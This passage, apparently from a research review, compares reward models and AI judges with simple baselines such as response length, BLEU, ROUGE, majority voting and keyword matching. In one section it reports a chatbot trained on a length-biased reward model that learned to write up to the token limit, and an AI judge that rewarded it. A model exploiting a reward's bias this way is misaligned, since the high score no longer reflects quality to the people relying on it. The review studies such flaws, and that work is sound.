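The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the 27B model. Both reward models beat response length by about 12 points, but they beat BLEU with five references by only two or three points, about what chance could produce with 889 comparisons.

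With references from a very small language model, BLEU did worse than counting words. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, it scored over 72%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, and Chang and colleagues found that agreement fell as the difference in length grew. So references have to be good and roughly similar in length to the responses.

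BLEU isn't really a simple baseline here, because a language model does the difficult part by writing the references. Once the references were written, though, a fast version of BLEU took 0.8 milliseconds per example, compared with 39 for the smaller reward model.

Agreement with users also varied by subject. On a larger set of about 18,000 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on maths and reasoning, where two correct solutions may share few phrases. The average of BLEU and a reward model's score, with both put on a common scale, matched users' choices more often than either did alone, so the two must make partly different mistakes.

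### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues next trained three language models with BLEU as the reward. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes eight responses to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. They trained on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained model's BLEU score was lowest. The references came from an existing dataset, and people had written slightly under half of them.

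For comparison, they also trained on the 8B Skywork model's scores, on random numbers, and by plain imitation of the reference answers. An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, graded the results on four benchmarks of chatbot prompts. These are the average scores:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
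| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Imitating the references, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU comes close to the reward model on two of the three and falls behind on the smallest. Other researchers had found that random rewards can improve some Qwen models' maths, so the random reward was a sensible control. It produced no improvement here, so the gain from BLEU is real.

But the last row suggests that most of the improvement came from good references, and that BLEU was one way to learn from them. Training the models to copy the references, without any scorer, did about as well as BLEU on Llama and better on both Qwen models. In a smaller run with 1,000 prompts, replacing the dataset's references with Gemini's overlong ones lowered the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B's score from 45.3 to 34.6, nearly the same as the untrained model's.

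Two of the paper's co-authors also compared the BLEU-trained and reward-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU version at least as good 67.5% of the time, and the other 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the BLEU version could exceed 50% without winning more often than it lost. The second annotator preferred the reward-trained version in the remaining 47.5% of cases, so if more than 5% of that person's verdicts were ties, the reward-trained version won more often than it lost. It seems fair to call the two versions comparable, but not to claim more than that.

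An automatic fact-checker scored the BLEU-trained version higher for factual accuracy than the reward-trained one on two sets of questions, and scored the two similarly on a third.

### When word overlap makes a chatbot worse

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, ran a similar experiment and got a very different result for word overlap. Their scorer, PrefBERT, is a small language model with 150 million parameters that takes a reference answer and a response as input. They trained it on 19,000 examples rated for quality from 1 to 5.

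They used it as a reward for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and compared it with three alternatives. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the response shares with the reference in the same order, allowing gaps. BERTScore compares words by meaning, using a language model's internal representations. The third was a general reward model with 3 billion parameters, which doesn't use a reference. GPT-4 scored the responses on a large test set, and four of the authors scored a sample covering 150 prompts. The table gives the share of responses that scored at least 4 out of 5.

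| Reward | GPT-4 | People | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53% | 38% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 41% | 42% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 48% | 41% | 180 |
| 3B reward model | 72% | 32% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 71% | 51% | 258 |
| Imitating the references | 14% | 13% | 146 |

PrefBERT beats both overlap measures no matter who judges the responses. The human results contain an error, because PrefBERT's overall 51% is lower than its figure on each of the three datasets, but it also leads ROUGE-L on every dataset, by between 7 and 27.5 points. GPT-4 rated the chatbot worse after training on ROUGE-L than with no training.

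The bottom row of the table suggests that overlap worked for Chang and colleagues and not here because of the references. Some of the references here came from casual Reddit answers and others from an older OpenAI model, and a chatbot that imitated them became dramatically worse. Rewarding a chatbot for resembling such answers tends to make it worse too. Chang and colleagues' references were good enough that imitating them helped, and they started from models with less training, which had more to learn from them. The choice of overlap measure is probably not the main reason, since they also tried BERTScore and it did about as well as BLEU.

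PrefBERT used the same poor references. From training on quality ratings, it presumably learned to score good responses highly even when they don't repeat the reference's wording, which no overlap formula can learn to do.

Within 60 steps of training with the 3B reward model, the chatbot was writing up to the 1,024-token limit on every response. GPT-4 rated this chatbot highest, while people rated it below the untrained chatbot and those trained with either overlap measure. An AI judge that favors long responses can give high marks to a reward model with the same bias, and only the human ratings reveal the problem. Singhal and colleagues had raised this danger about their own simulated annotators.

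### Overlap with a person's own opinion

Word overlap can be measured without a reference answer. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) compared a language model's statements with opinions that people had written. In this DeepMind study, groups of British participants wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model then drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and each participant rated how much they agreed with them.

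Bakker and colleagues trained their reward model to predict, from the question and one person's opinion, which of two statements that person would agree with more. They built it on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on about 10,400 pairs. They tested it against six baselines. One picked the longer statement. The other five picked the statement that shared more words with the person's opinion, as measured by BLEU, three versions of ROUGE, or tf-idf, which compares word counts and gives rare words more weight.

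The reward model beat all six baselines, both after its first round of training and after a second, which added only about one point of accuracy. Its advantage is unsurprising given the task, because "we should lower the limit" and "we should not lower the limit" share nearly all their words, yet someone who agrees with one will reject the other.

These are still good baselines. The overlap measures used the same opinion as the reward model, and Bakker and colleagues tuned the tf-idf baseline. But they didn't try adding several baselines together. Length and overlap measure different things, so even an equally weighted sum might have narrowed the gap. They also used the reward model to choose the best of 16 drafts. Participants agreed with the chosen drafts somewhat more than with a single random draft, but nobody checked how much they would have agreed with the longest of the 16.

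### Which 2023 findings hold for newer reward models?

Comparing a reward model's accuracy with that of ranking by length has held up as a check. On Chatbot Arena, ranking by length got 65.1% accuracy and the Skywork models got about 77%. On RewardBench, Nandakishore found that the longer response is usually the wrong choice. A reward model that can't beat length on pairs like these is a bad one. But the size of its lead depends as much on the pairs as on the model, so *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) splits its test pairs by whether the preferred response is longer or shorter. Ranking by length gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

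Newer reward models may follow length less closely. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five responses to each of 5,000 prompts and ranked the longest first 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, well below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023. However, *PIKA* pooled all the prompts, while Singhal and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, so the difference in method may explain part of the drop.

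Training results also disagree on how much reward models favor length. In 2025, Li and colleagues' reward model drove responses to the length limit. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged 554 tokens after training on the Skywork reward model and 686 after training on BLEU, while Llama's averaged 764 with Skywork and 578 with BLEU. Evidently only some recent reward models still push hard for length.

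Training a reward model to ignore length can make it less accurate when the better answer is the more elaborate one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) retrained a reward model after giving less weight to pairs in which the preferred response was longer. It tested the model on RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style on easy items and the plainer style on hard ones. Accuracy rose by 30 points to 72.0% on the hard items but fell by 41 points to 46.3% on the easy items, which is worse than guessing. The model had apparently switched from favoring longer responses to favoring shorter ones. The reweighting was an untuned, rough probe, so a gentler version might do less damage. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a milder form of this problem, in which strong debiasing can hurt performance on items where a simple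 heuristic would have given the right answer.

The 2023 claim that a length formula can replace a reward model in training has not been retested. Chang and colleagues trained chatbots on BLEU, on a reward model and on random numbers, but neither they nor Li and colleagues trained one on length. Neither group measured how much of the reward gain remained when comparing responses of similar length. The evidence for the claim still comes from reward models with 7 billion parameters and from 2023 AI judges that may have favoured long answers. A repeat would be inexpensive because the length reward takes almost no computation. It would need a strong current reward model, and people to directly compare a chatbot trained on that model with one trained on length.

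### Reward models against a majority vote

For maths problems, a simple baseline is to have a language model solve the problem many times and take the most common final answer. This uses neither length nor word overlap, and nobody has to read the working. It works because correct solutions reach the same number, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. If 12 of 32 solutions end in 204 and the other 20 are scattered over nine different numbers, this vote picks 204.

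The alternative is best-of-N sampling with a reward model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrajSelector*, compared the two methods on solutions by Qwen3-8B to problems from six maths contests. They tested seven existing reward models, most of which score a solution step by step. They also tested TrajSelector, a scorer of their own with 0.6 billion parameters. Adding up their results over all 260 problems gives the number solved by each method:

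| Method of choosing | From 16 solutions | From 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 104 | 104 |
| Seven existing reward models | 107 to 122 | 105 to 127 |
| Majority vote | 122 | 124 |
| TrajSelector | 130 | 137 |
| A perfect chooser | 161 | 168 |

Only one of the seven reward models, EurusPRM, did as well as the vote. The two tied at 16 solutions, and EurusPRM got three more problems right at 32, which is no real difference. The weakest, Math-Shepherd, was barely better than choosing at random. The reward models have about as many parameters as the model that wrote the solutions, so running them adds a good deal of computation, usually for a worse result.

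Picking the solution with the highest score is risky because one wrong solution with an inflated score is enough to lose the problem, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. A vote can still give the right answer when the pool contains a few such solutions, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong. With 32 solutions, the vote failed on 44 problems that had at least one correct solution, and these are the problems where a good scorer could improve on it.

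TrajSelector recovered some of it. It uses Qwen3-8B's internal state at the end of each step, not just the finished text, to estimate the chance that the step is right, then averages the estimates. Yu and colleagues trained it on 133,000 Qwen3-8B solutions that an automatic check had marked right or wrong. The seven other reward models weren't trained this way on Qwen3-8B's solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from TrajSelector's design and how much from its training data.

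*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to compare candidate solutions and choose one. This selector also consistently beat majority voting, with larger and more dependable gains in maths than in code. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) combines voting with a reward model. It first drops every answer that too few solutions reached, then uses the reward model's average score to choose among the rest, which protects against a lone wrong solution with a high score.

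The vote works only when answers can match exactly, so it can't choose among thirty-two different essays on the causes of a war. Where it does apply, it is a much stronger baseline than random choice, and a selector that beats only random choice hasn't justified its use. Length would also be worth testing here. Yu and colleagues don't report results for choosing the shortest solution, although they had all the solutions and could have found it with a word count.

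## Do AI judges grade better than length, keywords and simple statistics?

AI judges grade short science answers far better than length or word overlap does. Results on other tasks are mixed. Simple features did about as well as language models at marking grammar and punctuation in school essays, and in one study keyword matching found errors in X-ray reports more reliably than an AI judge did.

### Short answers

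Zhao and Li took their 996 answers from SciEntsBank, a public collection of students' answers to science questions. Each comes with a reference answer and an official label of correct or incorrect. Three language models (GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen) rated every answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria: naming the right concepts, relating them correctly, giving enough reasoning, not contradicting the reference and staying on the subject. An answer's score is the average of its five ratings, so the method is an equally weighted sum of features supplied by a language model.

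The baselines were length, word overlap, TF-IDF similarity and a logistic regression, the fitted five-feature model mentioned earlier. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), the overlap measure that favours rare words, gives each word in a text this weight:

weight = (times the word appears in the text) × log₂(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

With 1,000 texts, TF-IDF gives a weight of 1 to a word that appears in 500 of them, 2 to a word in 250, and 3 to a word in 125. The earlier reference was "plants make food from sunlight", and a wrong answer is "plants get food from soil". Assume that "plants", "food" and "from" weigh 1, "make" and "get" weigh 2, and "sunlight" and "soil" weigh 3. Multiplying the two weights of each shared word and adding the products gives 3. This sum is divided by the size of each text's list of weights (the square root of the sum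 of their squares, here 4 for both), so the similarity is 3/(4 × 4), or 0.19. Plain word overlap gave this wrong answer 43%, so TF-IDF does better here, because the words that differ are rarer than the shared ones.

| Scorer | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.585 | 43.4% |
| TF-IDF similarity | 0.710 | 61.2% |
| Word overlap | 0.741 | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression on five features | 0.756 | 67.6% |
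| Qianwen | 0.872 | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek | 0.900 | 83.3% |
| GPT | 0.909 | 79.0% |

On the real answers, TF-IDF did slightly worse than plain overlap. Only the language models beat the baseline of marking every answer incorrect, which would be right 75% of the time. Zhao and Li don't mention testing the regression on held-out answers, but testing it on the answers it was fitted to would have inflated its score. The judges' lead is therefore large and probably real, although SciEntsBank has been public since 2013 and the models may have seen some of its labels in training.

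The ratings suggest that the lead comes from judging whether a student relates concepts correctly, which a student can fail to do while using all the right words. The rating for this followed the official labels more closely than any other rating. For all three models, it also correlated better with the labels than the average of all five ratings did (0.65 against 0.63 for GPT), just as the best of the loan officers' financial ratios beat their equally weighted sum.

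A judge with a high AUC can still assign inaccurate marks. With a pass mark of 3 out of 4, Qianwen rejected 125 of the 250 correct answers. All three models misgraded the same 89 answers, so averaging their scores didn't help much, and the average had a slightly lower AUC than GPT alone.

### Essays

Some of what teachers mark in an essay is easy to count. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) used 781 ninth-grade and 764 twelfth-grade essays from a 2024 trial of Estonia's national exams. Two assessors marked each essay from 0 to 3 on nine criteria, and the target was the average of their marks. Versions of GPT and Gemini marked the essays one criterion at a time, with the rubric but no marked examples.

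Karjus and colleagues also fitted regressions for the five criteria about language. They measured 108 features of each essay, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the number of corrections by a spelling and grammar checker. They fitted the regressions on nine tenths of the essays and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every essay had been tested on. The regressions did about as well as the language models, or better, on all five criteria. Their lead was clearest for punctuation, spelling and formatting, especially in twelfth grade. The punctuation regression needed only three features, the checker's counts of missing, unnecessary and wrong punctuation marks.

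The comparison favours the regressions in several ways. They were trained on the assessors' marks, which reflect how strict the assessors were, while the language models were not. GPT-4.1 gave twelfth-grade essays an average of 4.7 points too many out of 27. The regressions could also output 1.5 when one assessor gave 1 and the other gave 2, but the language models were limited to whole numbers, so they were wrong by at least half a point in such cases. Karjus and colleagues also tried many combinations of method and features and reported the best, using the same essays to choose and to test. Only the last step of this baseline, the regression, is simple, because a grammar checker for Estonian is itself a sophisticated program.

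The other four criteria were the introduction, the use of sources, the argument and the conclusion. On these, the language models were not compared with any baseline, not even word count. The main results also lack a constant baseline, which would give every essay the average mark. Such a baseline can have a small error on a scale from 0 to 3, so a small error is weak evidence of skill.

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers*, report what looks like a much stronger result. They used 668 written responses to 12 medical education tasks. Seven raters had marked the responses against 160 criteria, most of them specific to one task, such as whether the student named at least one necessary examination. The researchers ran 11 essay scorers, nine of which were prompts that they tried with eight different language models. They then fitted a weighted sum of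 the resulting 203 scores per response to predict whether the response fell in the upper or lower half.

They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really belong to the class) with recall (the share of the class that the scorer flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, averaged over the two classes, was 92% when all the language models' scores were available and between 72% and 76% when only one model's were. The 92% is probably too high, because an evolutionary search chose which scores to use and appears to have evaluated candidate sets on the same test splits that produced the final figure. Each split had only about 134 responses, and the search kept 5,000 candidate sets at a time for 100 generations, so some sets will fit those responses by luck.

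Baumartz and colleagues report no length or keyword baseline, though length might do well on this task. Raters gave credit for things that a student mentioned, and a longer response has more chances to mention them. Baumartz and colleagues also found no relationship between a language model's size and its usefulness, across models ranging from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. This might mean that the prompts mattered more than the models, or that the scores mostly reflected something simple enough for the smallest model to detect. A word-count baseline would have helped distinguish these explanations.

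### Matching words or asking a judge

String matching against an answer key can reject a correct factual answer, even a short one. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap by the longest shared sequence of words, is often used to test correctness, with scores below 0.3 counted as wrong. If the key is "Paris" and the response is "The capital of France is Paris", the shared sequence is one word long. The score is twice that length divided by the total length of both texts, or 2/7 = 0.29, so the correct response fails. Exact matching is stricter and would reject even "It is Paris".

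*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE with an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 200 answers to questions people had typed into Google. Three annotators decided which answers were wrong. ROUGE and the judge both caught 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. ROUGE's F1 score was 0.565, and the judge's was 0.832.

That gap overstates the usual difference, because the sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Across three full sets of questions, ROUGE scores separated answers the judge marked correct from those it marked wrong with an AUC of 0.88 for one language model's answers and 0.83 for another's. ROUGE and the judge therefore usually agree, and the judge is more reliable when they disagree.

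String matching is less reliable when the same words can be right in one place and wrong in another. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studied AI agents that carry out requests by issuing structured commands, such as booking a flight with a departure city, a destination and a date. If the user hasn't given a date, an agent may invent one. Searching the conversation for each value in the command is an unreliable way to catch this. Only 73% of the legitimate values appeared there word for word, since a user may say "tomorrow" and leave the agent to work out the date. And 51% of the invented values also appeared somewhere in the conversation, often in connection with something else.

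String matching had an AUC of 0.670, compared with 0.915 for a judge with 4 billion parameters that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh had trained on 16,000 labelled commands. On unfamiliar tasks, string matching scored 0.731 and the judge scored 0.884. A person had checked all the labels in both tests. However, the judge's advantage may not carry over to every agent. When a different agent issued the commands, the judge's AUC on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.630.

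A keyword matcher scored higher than an AI judge in a study of chest X-rays. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, asked six AI models about 856 X-ray images and used both methods to check the responses for errors. The keyword matcher looked for 12 findings, such as pneumonia, recognised denials such as "no evidence of", and compared the findings in each response with labels extracted from the radiologist's report. The judge, Google's Gemini, received the labels and the report itself. Two of the researchers also annotated 250 responses by hand. Against their annotations, the keyword matcher had an F1 of 0.959 and the judge, on 210 of the responses, had 0.907.

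The judge's figure is even less impressive than it looks, because a judge that flagged every response would have had an F1 of 0.901. This one flagged 205 of the 210 responses as containing an error, including 34 of the 38 that the annotators had passed. Wang and Li correctly attribute the judge's low chance-corrected agreement to the rarity of error-free responses, but that rarity also means this test can't show much skill. The judge also looked for mistakes that the keyword matcher ignored, such as a wrong location or faulty reasoning, so it had more reasons to flag a response. A list of keywords and some rules about negation were enough for the narrower job of spotting 12 named findings.

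### Length as a detector of factual errors

Without an answer key, researchers often look for signs that a language model was unsure of its answer. *The Illusion of Progress* tests several ways to detect this uncertainty on answers by two small models, Llama and Mistral. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer was to the model that wrote it. Semantic entropy samples ten answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ. Eigenscore makes a similar comparison using the model's internal representations. The paper compares these methods with three length rules: the length of one answer, the average length of the ten samples, and how much their lengths vary.

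| Detector | AUC, Llama | AUC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Longer answers were more often wrong. The best detector beat the best length rule for both models, but only by 0.02 or 0.03, and some detectors did worse than length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may measure little besides length while requiring more computation. But the best length rule was different for each model, and choosing it after seeing the results makes length look more effective than it is. GPT-4o-mini, rather than people, also labelled the answers. If it judged long answers too harshly, that would also exaggerate how well length detects errors.

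Length did even better in the X-ray study. A regression using only the length of a response predicted errors with an AUC of 0.843, and adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the case raised this only to 0.858. (Length had an AUC of 0.782 over all the responses. A regression on length alone ranks responses just as length does, so the two figures presumably come from different sets of responses.)

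Length predicted errors mostly by distinguishing one type of question from another. Wang and Li asked each model for a description of the image, a yes-or-no answer about one finding, and a list of possible diagnoses. The models that write free text answered the yes-or-no questions in a few hundred characters, and between 21% and 65% of those answers had errors. Their lists of diagnoses were several times longer and had errors at least 96% of the time. Within a single type, the AUC of length was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 (slightly worse than guessing) for yes-or-no answers. Longer responses also mention more findings, which gives the keyword matcher more chances to find a wrong one.

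Comparing texts of similar length avoids this problem. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did so for their invented values, splitting the agents' commands into four equal groups by length. The judge's AUCs ranged from 0.894 to 0.968 across the groups, so it was detecting something other than length. Their own detector, which reads the agent's internal states, beat the judge in every group, with AUCs between 0.955 and 0.980. Among the longest tenth of commands, the detector's AUC was 0.865 and the judge's was 0.803, but there were only 31 of these commands, too few to tell the two apart.

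### What happened with earlier trained metrics

Before prompted judges became common, researchers trained small language models to score summaries and dialogue without a reference answer. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared several of these metrics with measures that capture little of what makes a text good.

Human raters judged how faithful summaries from 16 systems were to the news articles. The simple measure was density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. A summary that copies long passages is unlikely to contain anything false, but density can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. DAE, the better of the two trained metrics, correlated at 0.38 with the human ratings, about the same as density did, and at 0.76 with density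 itself. The other, FactCC, did worse than density and correlated more strongly with density than with the human ratings.

Durmus and colleagues then compared the systems in pairs and checked how often each measure picked the one that people had rated more faithful.

| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
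| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Metric trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

The second column covers the best systems of the time, which people most needed to compare. Density and both established metrics did worse than guessing on these systems. To build the last metric, Durmus and colleagues added a component that predicts density from the model's internal representation, and trained the model to make those predictions fail. Without this step, the same model scored only 27.7% on the harder pairs. So relying on density made the metrics less accurate on these pairs, even though it had hardly hurt their overall score.

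Results were similar for dialogue. Durmus and colleagues scored each response by combining its length with its perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, without using the preceding conversation. On one of three datasets, this combination agreed with human ratings better than any trained metric did. On another it came close to the best trained metric, and on the third, perplexity alone was about as good as the best metric.

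These metrics were much weaker than today's judges, so their failures don't show that a current judge relies on copying or length. The method is still useful, because a high score over a wide range of systems can hide a complete failure on the ones people want to rank.

### Are judges worse at grading long texts?

Most tests of judges use responses of a few hundred tokens. Chen and colleagues collected expert-judged outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys, stories, long solutions to problems and medical reviews. They ran eight judges with and without rubrics and reference answers. Accuracy averaged 56% over the 32 combinations, and the best reached 67%. Some combinations fell below 50%, partly because unmatched ties and missing verdicts counted as wrong.

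To see whether length was the cause, Chen and colleagues sorted the outputs in each of six datasets into four groups by length. They tested four strong judges without rubrics or references. Accuracy generally fell with length on the scientific surveys, the long solutions and one set of research reports. On the other set of research reports, it peaked in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer stories, and the medical reviews showed no clear pattern. Length alone therefore doesn't explain why judges struggle with these texts.

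In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the direction of the molecule was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain direction, which was the whole difficulty. The judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Word counts would make the same mistake, but their results wouldn't depend on the order in which two texts are presented. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the stories in each pair, GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 79% of the pairs.

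The main comparison has no length baseline, although Chen and colleagues already had the text lengths needed to compute one. The judges averaged 56%, so a rule that always picked the longer or the shorter text wouldn't need to be very good to match them.

### Where do judges win?

The table below lists the comparisons, with the strongest simple rule for each task where there was one. It omits the length results for factual errors, because those compared length with uncertainty measures rather than with judges.

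| Task | Measure | Simple baseline | Judge or trained metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short science answers (Zhao and Li) | AUC | 0.756 (five features) | 0.872 to 0.909 |
| Language criteria in school essays (Karjus and colleagues) | Average error | Similar or smaller | Similar or larger |
| Medical education responses (Baumartz and colleagues) | F1 | Not tested | 72% to 76% with one model, 92% pooled |
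| Wrong answers to search questions (*The Illusion of Progress*) | F1 | 0.565 (ROUGE) | 0.832 |
| Invented values in commands (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh) | AUC | 0.670 (string match) | 0.915 |
| Errors in X-ray responses (Wang and Li) | F1 | 0.959 (keywords) | 0.907 |
| Ranking summarisers, 2022 (Durmus and colleagues) | Pairwise accuracy | 81.0% (density) | 80.4% |
| Long texts (Chen and colleagues) | Accuracy | Not tested | 56% on average |

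The three cases where the judges clearly won have two things in common. Right and wrong responses use many of the same words, so telling them apart requires working out what the words mean together. The judge also has something definite to check the responses against, such as a reference answer or the user's own request. Chen and colleagues' results support the second point. When judges had to decide whether a long solution had reached the correct answer, giving them a reference answer raised their average accuracy from 55% to 82%. References helped much less with research reports, which have no single correct answer.

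Simple rules hold their own when the thing being graded is itself countable, such as missing commas or mentions of 12 known findings. They can also match a trained scorer when the test set mixes very different cases. Density could rank summarisers that copied a lot against those that copied little, and length could separate lists of diagnoses from yes-or-no answers. In both cases much of the advantage disappeared once the comparison was between similar cases. (A scorer's success without the question or source text is a further sign of an easy test, and a later section takes it up.)

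Counting wins on each side is a poor way to estimate how often judges beat simple rules in general, because published comparisons aren't a random sample. People who build a scorer have a reason to publish when it wins and little reason to improve the baseline. *The Illusion of Progress* and the paper by Durmus and colleagues set out to expose weak evaluations, and researchers with that aim are likely to choose tasks where they suspect a simple rule will do well. Many other evaluations include no simple baseline, so nobody knows whether the judge would have beaten one.

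## How well can a scorer do without seeing the question or the source?

A partial-input baseline is a scorer that sees only part of what it needs, such as a translation without the original or the answer "42" without the question. It can't check whether the translation is faithful or the answer is right, so if it still beats the constant baseline, it must be using something else. In several fields, partial-input baselines have done far better than they should. Sometimes the cause is a flaw in the test data or the measure of success, but a scorer can also work out much of the hidden part from what is left.

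### Guessing the label from half of the example

The best-known results come from natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The program shouldn't be able to tell which from the hypothesis alone, because "a man is asleep" is true of some scenes and false of others.

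To build SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption (the premise) and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypotheses, without the captions. It got 67.0% of the labels right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which has more varied premises, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%.

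The workers' writing habits made the labels easier to predict without the caption. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", and for neutral, they added a plausible detail, such as a reason. Length also helped predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their example of entailment changed dogs in a field to animals outdoors, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in the data.

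Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets, using a small neural network. The network beat the constant baseline on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. On a dataset that a program generated from older annotations, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system that read both sentences scored 80.6%. On another dataset, the network and the constant baseline both scored 85.3%.

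Language models leave similar clues when they write the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models seem to leave some of the same clues. Preference pairs written by language models, like those in RLCD, could have the same problem. The clues can also be very simple. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a regression on single words and negations predicted with more than 78% accuracy which hypotheses would make a hypothesis-only model confident.

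Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences got 93.4% of the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard examples by definition, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be using the premise a good deal.

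### Scoring a translation without reading it

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks automatic metrics by how well their scores for translations match human scores. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested this ranking by adding three metrics that should do badly, called sentinels. One is given only the source sentence, one only the candidate translation and one only the reference translation. They built all three on the same language model and trained them on human scores from earlier years.

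The candidate-only sentinel can legitimately score grammar and fluency, but the source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot distinguish a good translation from a bad one. Yet when Perrella and colleagues computed one correlation over all the Chinese-to-English translations in the 2023 competition, the source-only sentinel came fourth, while GEMBA-MQM, a judge based on GPT-4, came seventh.

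The source-only sentinel does well because some sentences are harder to translate than others. Suppose people give three translations of an easy sentence 95, 90 and 85, and three translations of a hard one 60, 55 and 50. A sentinel that gives every translation of the easy sentence 90 and every translation of the hard one 55 has a correlation of 0.97 with the human scores, although it can't identify the best translation of either sentence.

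The solution is to compute the correlation separately for each source sentence and then average the results. With this change, the source-only sentinel fell to last place, the candidate-only sentinel fell from third to eleventh, tied with BLEU, and GEMBA-MQM rose to joint first. GEMBA-MQM uses GPT-4 as a judge and, unlike the sentinels, was not trained on human translation scores, so it had less chance to learn which sentences usually get low marks.

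The four trained metrics that beat the sentinels in the pooled ranking may also have learned this shortcut. Their scores correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel's (0.69 to 0.75) than with people's (0.63 to 0.65). This is only suggestive because, as Perrella and colleagues acknowledge, the metrics and the sentinel are similar models trained on largely the same data, so one would expect them to agree. XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the four, provides more direct evidence. It almost never gave a score above 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, though people rated many of these as perfect or nearly so.

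DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, repeated the comparison on the next year's English-to-German data, ranking 26 metrics in four ways:

| How metric and human scores are compared | Source-only sentinel | Candidate-only sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| One correlation over all translations | 13th | 10th |
| A correlation for each source sentence, averaged | Joint last | 11th |
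| Pairwise accuracy, counting correct ties | Joint last | 6th |
| Correlation between differences in score | Joint last | 16th |

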